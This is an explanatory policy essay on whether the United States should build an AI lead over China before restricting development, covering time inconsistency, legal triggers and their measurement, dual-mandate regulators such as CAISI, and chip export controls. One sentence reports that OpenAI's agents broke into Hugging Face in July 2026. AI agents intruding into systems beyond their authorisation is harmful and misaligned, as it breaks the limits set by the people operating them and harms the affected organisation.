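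## Taking the lead first and restricting later

No agreement with China yet limits AI development, and some Americans think their country should first build a longer lead and then use it to slow down. The government would keep rules light while the lead grows, then tighten them once the lead is secure or a danger appears. This is the most moderate form of the argument that regulation would make the United States lose the race, because its supporters want the lead partly to give the country time to be careful.

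### The case for waiting

Early rules are likely to target the wrong risks. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Rules written for those models could easily have missed the dangers that came later with agents.

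A lead also gives governments time to regulate. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. China would not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. If the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures, and governments might be reluctant to require any. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions.

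The leader may also be able to set terms for others. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance. That is less certain, because a country two years behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a joint slowdown, the leader waits while its rival catches up. An American government that wanted both Chinese restraint and a permanent lead would be asking China to accept much more than the rival does in that model.

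People who want a longer lead disagree about how to get one. American Global Strategies recommends low regulation and doubts that slowing China slightly will decide the contest. It also wants Congress to write the AI Action Plan into law so that a later president cannot reverse it. That would make the light rules last, but a future Congress would have to tighten them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose restricting China's access to American technology instead. They estimate that America leads China by about eight months and believe the lead could exceed two years. They cite an industry estimate that preventing distillation would add about seven months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise America's advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold,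 which they expect to add several more months. For the lead to reach two years, these controls and their other measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, would together have to add at least nine months.

The government can extend the American lead without keeping rules light for American developers. Fist and colleagues want Congress to make developers disclose more about their risks now, while the government extends the lead. Anthropic also favors tighter chip controls and action against distillation, though it has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models.

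### How long a lead lasts once the leader slows down

Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months and that restraint slows its progress by a fraction *d*. (In the earlier sums, *d* was a number of months.) If China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by *d* months every month, so it lasts

*L* / *d* months

With a six-month lead (*L* = 6), a 10% slowdown uses up the lead in 60 months, a 50% slowdown in 12, and a complete pause in six.

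A country with a six-month lead can delay its progress by a total of six months before its rival catches up, whether it slows down slightly for a long time or sharply for a short time. In 60 months at 90% of full speed, it makes 54 months' worth of progress, six fewer than it could have made. In 12 months at half speed, it makes six months' worth, also six fewer. A government that wanted to keep three months of the lead in reserve could use only the other three for delay.

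That is less than most people who want to slow down are asking for. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Slowing down that much while a rival keeps its pace would take a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is what Anthropic hopes for in 2028. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, and concludes that it probably needs an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating one.

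The lead lasts longer if part of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, a point that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also make. Let *k* be that part, as a share of the whole. When the leader slows by *d*, the rival slows by *kd*, and the lead lasts

*L* / (*d*(1 − *k*)) months

The American government could also try to stop the copying. If it succeeded, the rival's speed would fall to 1 − *k* whatever the leader did. The lead would shrink only if *d* were larger than *k*, and would then last *L* / (*d* − *k*) months. The table shows how long a six-month lead lasts if a quarter of China's progress comes from copying, a figure invented for the example.

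| American slowdown | China keeps its pace | China copies and slows too | The United States stops the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 months | 80 months | The lead grows |
| 25% | 24 months | 32 months | The lead stays at six months |
| 50% | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months |

In this simple model, stopping the copying always works at least as well as giving China less to copy. The two have the same effect in a complete pause, when American companies produce nothing new. The third column is probably too optimistic about the near term, because Chinese companies could keep distilling the American models already on sale. An American slowdown would hinder them only after they had learned what they could from those models.

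*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow research more than its lead in months suggests. Its larger advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which Parrack considers a lead of several years. A cap on the computing power used for research would let companies keep their chips and continue selling AI to customers. This is a good reason to think a slowdown need not be a lasting defeat. It is less reassuring if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a rival that got ahead in research might then pull away before the United States could use its extra chips to catch up.

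### Why the later restriction may never come

These calculations assume that a government with a lead would actually use it to restrict AI. The main difficulty is what economists call time inconsistency: a promise that is best to make today may not be best to keep later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this with a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). To keep people from living there, a government can announce that it will never build flood defenses. But people build houses there anyway because they foresee that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist.

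A government that promises to restrict AI later has a similar problem. When the time comes, it will want to keep its promise only if

harm prevented > value of the lost lead + value of the investments that the restriction would ruin

Companies increase the last term whenever they build a data center or hire staff. If they expect the government to give way, they will build more than they would if they believed its promise, which in turn makes the government more likely to give way. Companies' own promises have the same weakness. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. He gives no test or date for this, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would lose money if it stopped.

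A promise to restrict AI later is harder to keep when a rival stays close. The American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, so a government that had decided to wait for a 12-month lead before restricting AI would have spent most of that time waiting. If it had promised to act once the lead was "secure", without giving a number, it could have kept waiting even after the lead reached 12 months.

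The industry may also resist later restrictions. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Both groups would still have these motives after the lead grew. Investors do not always punish restraint. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long slowdown.

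The events of 2026 partly tested this approach, since a danger did appear. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, President Trump considered tighter controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). Companies signed the voluntary accord in September, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

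Anton Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), expects the government to restrict AI but worries about how. He thinks Congress and the president may soon be willing to constrain AI whether or not China agrees to do the same. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models. The administration's temporary ban on two Anthropic models in June, under a law meant for exports, was a small example. Fist and colleagues similarly fear a backlash that ends in broad bans on data centers. So a government that delays restrictions to protect the industry may eventually impose more damaging ones.

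### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that any government faces with a new technology. At first, the government could easily change the technology's course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei's comparison with bacteria illustrates how little a government knows at first, and the investments in the inequality above are part of what makes later changes expensive.

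People who would lead first and restrict later stress how little anyone knows early on about a technology's effects. Collingridge instead saw this ignorance as a reason to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Officials can fix a mistaken reporting threshold in a few months, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. So although ignorance is a good argument against rigid early rules, it is a poor argument against rules that help the government learn.

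AI may also leave governments little time to act once they know enough to regulate it. Leicht points out that passing a bill can take longer than developing a new generation of models. If automated research speeds up progress, a government that starts drafting a law once the danger is clear may finish several model generations too late.

### The rush before a restriction

Announcing a restriction in advance can speed up the activity it will later limit. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called one form of this the green paradox in 2008. If owners of oil and coal expect governments to tax carbon heavily in the future, they have a reason to sell more now.

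The evidence for the green paradox is mixed. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (2014), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf tested it on the American acid rain program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which took effect in 1995. They found that coal prices fell between those dates, as the theory predicts, and some indication that power plants used more coal. But they found no increase in the use of high-sulfur coal, the kind that causes most acid rain, and concluded that market conditions and other regulations had prevented the paradox.

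Stronger evidence comes from forestry. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and under the Endangered Species Act a landowner can lose the right to cut trees where it lives. Lueck and Michael, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to woodpecker colonies, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and to cut them young, which kept the birds from settling there.

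An AI developer that expects limits on new models has a similar reason to finish them early, especially if the law will exempt models that already exist when it takes effect. But frontier developers are already moving fast and have few idle chips, so they may not be able to train much sooner. They could more easily release model weights early, since that takes very little time. Chip buyers can rush too. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls.

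Expected restrictions can also slow an industry down. A data center takes years to pay for itself, so a company that foresees strict limits may decide not to build one. The net effect on AI is hard to predict. A government can reduce the rush by giving short notice and by applying the restriction to existing models as well as new ones. A policy of restricting "later" increases the rush because it gives companies years of notice.

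### Making a later restriction believable

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better by binding themselves to rules than by deciding each case as it comes. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a related request for the tools to slow AI down, rather than for an immediate slowdown. One signatory urged that these tools be ready "before we need them".

The most direct way to bind a government is to write a trigger into law, a condition that brings a restriction into force without a new decision. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would work this way, because each new frontier model would trigger it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Their sample company would cut that share from 64% to 19% and use most of the freed chips to serve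 customers. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider a year too short to prevent disaster and would use it to set up a more durable system.

Fist and colleagues would tie restraint more closely to danger. They want CAISI to set thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI automates AI research, along with "if-then" commitments about what should happen when a model reaches them. But as they describe it, crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources from automated research to safety and other uses. That is much weaker than a legal trigger, though a badly set threshold would also do less damage.

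Triggers are of little use if nobody is watching for them, so a government that means to restrict later needs testers and information now. Fist and colleagues recommend a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. They also describe two bills from the summer of 2026 that cover models a company uses internally before release, where a dangerous acceleration would probably begin:

- The **FRONTIER Act** would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
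- The **AI Incident Reporting Act** would require a report when an internal model, without being prompted, has shown that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

These duties fit Collingridge's advice well, because they put little burden on developers if the danger turns out to be small. Periodic reports may still come too slowly. Leicht asks what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

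Congress could also grant the power to restrict before anyone needs it. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block unsafe models, so officials would no longer have to repurpose export control law in an emergency. This would remove one cause of delay, the need to pass a new law, but it would not solve time inconsistency, because an official with the power to block a model could still decide that the lead matters more.

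When light rules have an expiry date, those who want to keep them have to act. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have lasted ten years, as Abiri notes, while the House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three. If developers release a new generation of models every four months, they would release 30 generations in ten years and nine in three. But Congress can renew an exemption. In 1998 it barred taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Amodei would rather let the states keep most of their freedom to act. Mowshowitz quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let a state tighten its rules even if the federal government never did.

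### The difficulty of measuring a trigger

The main objection to triggers is that nobody can reliably tell when a model has met one. The independent evaluator METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and tried to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. A regulator could demand such evidence but might not be able to publish it, and outsiders would then have to take the regulator's word on whether a company had met the trigger.

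Simpler measures are easier to check but are weaker indicators of danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit.

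Caps on computing power have a different weakness. Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. A company might, for example, count research as service to customers. Larsen and Dean try to prevent this with independent audits, and their sample disclosure also records how much of its customer traffic a company trains on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee its actions. A company would find it harder to manipulate all three measures than any one of them, but a law would still have to specify what happens when they conflict.

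Whether doubt about a model's danger stops development depends on who has to resolve it. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous before they can restrict it, an assessment as uncertain as METR's would let development continue. Pachocki's proposal puts the burden on developers, who would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The same uncertainty would hold them back, sometimes when there was no danger. If a rival kept its pace, a country with a six-month lead would lose it once such false alarms had caused six months of delay in total.

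## When one government promotes and restrains the same industry

If a law limits what frontier models may do, someone has to decide when a model has crossed the limit. In the United States, that could be officials whose own department is trying to help the company that built the model. The Commerce Department promotes American exports, decides which AI chips companies may sell to China, and houses CAISI, the center that tests frontier models. A public body that must both promote and police an industry has a dual mandate. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* quotes a letter to officials in which Senator Jim Banks applies the phrase to AI policy as a whole, describing a "dual mandate of winning the AI race" while handling security problems.

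### Why promotion usually gets more attention

Agencies in many other fields have had to pursue conflicting goals. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) draws on economics and political science to explain which goals they neglect. An agency tends to neglect a goal if pursuing it makes another goal harder to reach and outsiders have trouble measuring progress on it. Safety often meets both conditions. Progress on it is harder to measure than new data centers or dollars of exports because nobody can count the attacks that a test prevented.

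A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an official spends a share *x* of her time on promotion and the rest on preventing accidents. Both have diminishing returns, so promotion is worth √*x* to the country and prevention is worth √(1 − *x*). The country does best if she splits her time evenly. But her superiors see all the benefits of promotion and only a fraction *m* of the benefits of prevention, so she gets credit for

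√*x* + *m*√(1 − *x*)

She gets the most credit when *x* / (1 − *x*) = 1 / *m*², where *x* is the share of her time she spends on promotion and *m* is the share of what prevention achieves that her superiors notice. She will spend 80% of her time on promotion if they notice half of what prevention achieves, and 94% if they notice a quarter.

This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor too friendly with the industry. Biber stresses that the distortion can arise even when an agency shares the goals of the politicians who oversee it. In principle, the agency could correct it by measuring the neglected goal better, which would raise *m*. But Biber finds that habit, staff training and the agency's sense of its main mission often get in the way.

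Having several missions can also weaken officials' motivation. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard partly to show that they are talented. This incentive is weaker when an agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders aren't sure which ones it is really pursuing. A department that says it will both win the AI race and keep AI safe, without saying which comes first, fits that description well.

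The bias can also favor caution. Biber notes that the Food and Drug Administration has to approve good drugs quickly and keep dangerous ones off the market. Injuries from an approved drug can make the news, while a patient who dies waiting for a drug may never have heard of it. Officials who are blamed only for the injuries will approve drugs too slowly. So an agency's bias depends on which of its mistakes people notice, and that can change after a disaster.

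### Three agencies that did both

The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known American example. In 1954, Congress made it responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and ensuring that reactors were safe. By the late 1960s, critics were saying that its safety rules were too weak. Their case grew stronger after small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, when emergency cooling water largely failed to reach a model of a reactor core. The commission held hearings on the problem in 1972 and 1973, which revealed that some of its own experts doubted its assurances.

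In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the commission. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated reactors, and a separate agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The government made the change partly out of concern about safety and partly because, after the oil crisis of 1973, it wanted a larger agency for energy research.

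From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to both promote civil aviation and keep it safe. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA. Years earlier, they had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, but the FAA had not required them. That October, Congress took some of the promotional language out of the FAA's mandate and made safety the agency's highest priority.

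The change was smaller than it sounds. The legislators who settled the final text said they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organization or functions. The law still required the head of the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and in 2009 Biber cited that duty as an example of conflicting goals.

In the third case, the government itself had money at stake. From 1982, the Minerals Management Service leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and enforced the safety rules on their rigs. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come at the expense of safety oversight.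 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup within a month of the explosion. By October 2011, one office handled leases, another safety, and a third collected the money.

### Whether separation worked

Separation did not quickly solve the problem at any of the three. In March 1979, four years after the NRC began work, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had inherited its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau created in the oil agency's breakup still had long-known weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

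The FAA has the most mixed record. Flying on American airlines became much safer in the two decades after 1996, for many reasons besides the new mandate. But the FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. The FAA's legal mandate no longer listed promotion beside safety as it once had, but the agency still depended on Boeing for expertise. An AI regulator would have this problem too, because few people outside the frontier developers know how their newest models work.

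Three agencies are too few to settle the question. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, compared a broad set of American federal agencies and found that those with more programs performed worse. Staff who had to support and restrain the same people were less sure how their work served the agency's goals, which helps explain the result. But Carrigan warns that the usual remedies can do harm. If an agency ranks its goals, it may neglect the lower ones, and if it separates them, the people responsible may fail to coordinate.

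*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show when it is better to keep conflicting missions in one agency. In the model, staff do perform worse when they are unsure which goal has priority. But if the tasks behind the goals depend on each other, splitting the agency may be worse still. For example, staff who lease out the seabed need to know where drilling is dangerous. Coordination also matters most where uncertainty about priorities does the most damage, so the harm done by a dual mandate isn't enough to show that a split would help.

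Critics of the NRC make the opposite complaint, that separating regulation from promotion made the agency too cautious. President Trump wrote in a May 2025 executive order that the government had authorized 133 reactors that were eventually completed between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard for the drawbacks of such caution. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design for approval.

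The incentives support this criticism. A regulator whose only job is safety takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for a reactor that opens on time. The historical comparison is weaker. It includes the NRC's first years in the productive period, and utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s because growth in electricity demand had slowed and interest rates were high. The only two reactors both authorized and completed since 1978, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of problems during construction. Regulation probably raised costs for a struggling industry, but it was not the only thing holding the industry back.

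Politicians have since moved partway back toward a dual mandate. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy, and Trump's 2025 order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. Such a deadline could also suit an AI regulator, because it makes delay visible without making the regulator responsible for the industry's profits. But a rushed official may approve a model that needed more testing.

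### The same conflict in AI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" and said the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation.

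CAISI kept the job of testing models for hacking, biological and chemical risks. It also gained the promotional job of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in an American model, it may now also have to argue that Europeans should not regulate that model too strictly. It also has a practical reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it tests their models by agreement with them. The new name does not prove that its tests became weaker.

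The government is also a customer of these companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A bad test result could now embarrass the agency that bought the model as well as the developer. But a large customer can also insist on tests before it buys, which a regulator without legal powers cannot do. Government purchasing can therefore weaken or strengthen restraint of these companies, depending on whether the buyer is free to refuse the deal.

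Ownership creates a more direct conflict. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, so it now loses money when a rule lowers Intel's value. A similar stake in a company that builds frontier models, which Intel does not, would matter more for safety. The closest known arrangement to that is the government's share of the money from chip sales to China.

### How chip export controls work

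An export control makes it illegal to sell a listed product to certain countries without a license. For AI chips, companies apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department. BIS can review applications case by case or with a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them. The controls also cover many chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so they apply to Nvidia chips produced in Taiwan. Other controls limit sales of the machines and memory that China needs to make its own AI chips.

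BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the limit, does 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400.

| Chip or limit | Approximate TPP |
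|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 |
| Main limit for sales to China without a license, from October 2023 | 4,800 |
| H200 | 15,800 |
| Limit for case-by-case review, from January 2026 | 21,000 |
| B200, from the newer Blackwell generation | 36,000 |

A limit like this is easy to check, but chipmakers can easily design around it. After the first controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model that startled Washington in January 2025. BIS had extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 calculates slowly but moves data in and out of memory almost as fast as the H200, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model.

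Export controls on chips appeal to a government with both aims because they restrain a rival without limiting what American developers can build. They can also help those developers by reducing competition for scarce chips. An administration can therefore oppose rules for its own AI companies and still support strict export controls.

But companies that make and rent out chips are also part of the AI industry, and they bear the cost. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one tightening of the rules in November 2026 had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business within weeks. A government that wants to sell American chips to the world will face objections from these companies whenever it limits where they may sell.

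### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell even the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them. The government had justified the restriction on national security grounds, but it reversed course as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its limits on exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need. China processes about 90% of these minerals, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* points out, so the United States could not easily get them elsewhere.

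In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under these licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging for a license application. It also gave the government a reason unrelated to security to approve sales. The arrangement produced little revenue, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

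In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20. The government would take 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for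 Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a new tariff on semiconductors used the same performance thresholds. Because most of these chips come from Taiwan, sending them to the United States for testing lets the government charge an import tariff instead of an export tax.

Officials defended this relaxation mainly as promotion. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump said it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. If they are right, this is close to what Biber's theory predicts,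 since approvals are easier to count than the harm from a chip in the wrong data center.

Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China by late February 2026, according to a Commerce official cited in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

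The approvals were much larger than the early shipments. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two sellers had requested. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports these figures from a House committee and notes that the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Sales were substantial by the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). If the 25% payment applied to all these sales, the government would have received about $600 million for the quarter.

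### The reversal of November 2026

Policy tightened again because of a scandal. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American authorities suspect it of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia reinstated him within weeks.

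The scandal also caused a dispute between two departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If Trump's explanation is right, concern for trade and diplomacy was enough to delay the restrictions, even without a request from a chip company.

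On 16 November, BIS filed a rule restricting the main legal way around the controls. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American-owned buyers.

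The same rule loosened other restrictions by formally ending most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from Biden's last days in office that the Trump administration had never enforced. That system would also have controlled exports of certain model weights. The government therefore made it harder for China to rent American chips while dropping a control on American models.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, though no law required this and its licenses have not been the obstacle. Blackwell chips remain off limits. Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. On 3 December, senators of both parties questioned Huang for hours about smuggling, and he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing*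 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Dependence or a shorter lead

Supporters of chip sales to China think the sales help the United States stay ahead. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, and that software does not easily run on other chips. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers, less revenue and less software written for their chips if Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia. In July 2025, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Revenue from the sales also helps American companies pay for their next generation of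 chips.

This argument assumes that China will let itself become dependent, which its government has tried hard to avoid. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the White House AI adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. Later sales show that Chinese companies still wanted the chips when Beijing allowed them to buy. But a government that aims for self-sufficiency will let in foreign chips mainly while its own are too few or too weak, which is also when foreign chips help it most to catch up. A buyer that loses access also keeps the chips already in its data centers, so ending sales would take time to hurt it.

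The effect on the American lead is easier to calculate. Suppose, in line with Parrack's estimate, that the United States has 90 units of AI computing power and China has 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If American companies sell China five units that would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the ratio falls to 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. If the five units are extra production that takes nothing from American buyers, the ratio falls to 90 to 15, or 6 to 1. Protecting American supply, as the January rule is meant to do, therefore prevents only a small part of the loss, because most of it comes from China's gain.

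Computing power isn't the same as a lead in models, and nobody knows exactly how many months of lead five units would correspond to. But the argument for sales holds only if the long-term benefit of dependence exceeds a loss that begins as soon as the chips are running. That seems more plausible for weak chips, which Chinese companies can replace with their own, than for the H200. Huang's second principle, that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country, is compatible with selling older chips but gives little guidance on how many China should get.

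Opponents of chip sales to China can also overstate their case. At the House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, though they also warned about wider access to advanced chips. A complete ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, so its former customers had to find other suppliers.

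### What the controls have achieved

The clearest effect is on the number of chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In the letter it sent Lutnick that December, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that controls on chipmaking machines and advanced memory had kept Chinese factories from producing the key components in large quantities. As evidence, it noted that Huawei's newer 910D chip was less capable than its 910C, which had relied on parts illegally obtained from Taiwan. The committee advocates strict controls and was arguing against the H200 decision, but the Wall Street Journal had also reported that the Chinese government was rationing factory capacity, which a shortage would explain.

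By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips, more than four times Kessler's own estimate of Huawei's maximum output for 2025. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, sales promotion would have undone much of what the controls on chipmaking had achieved.

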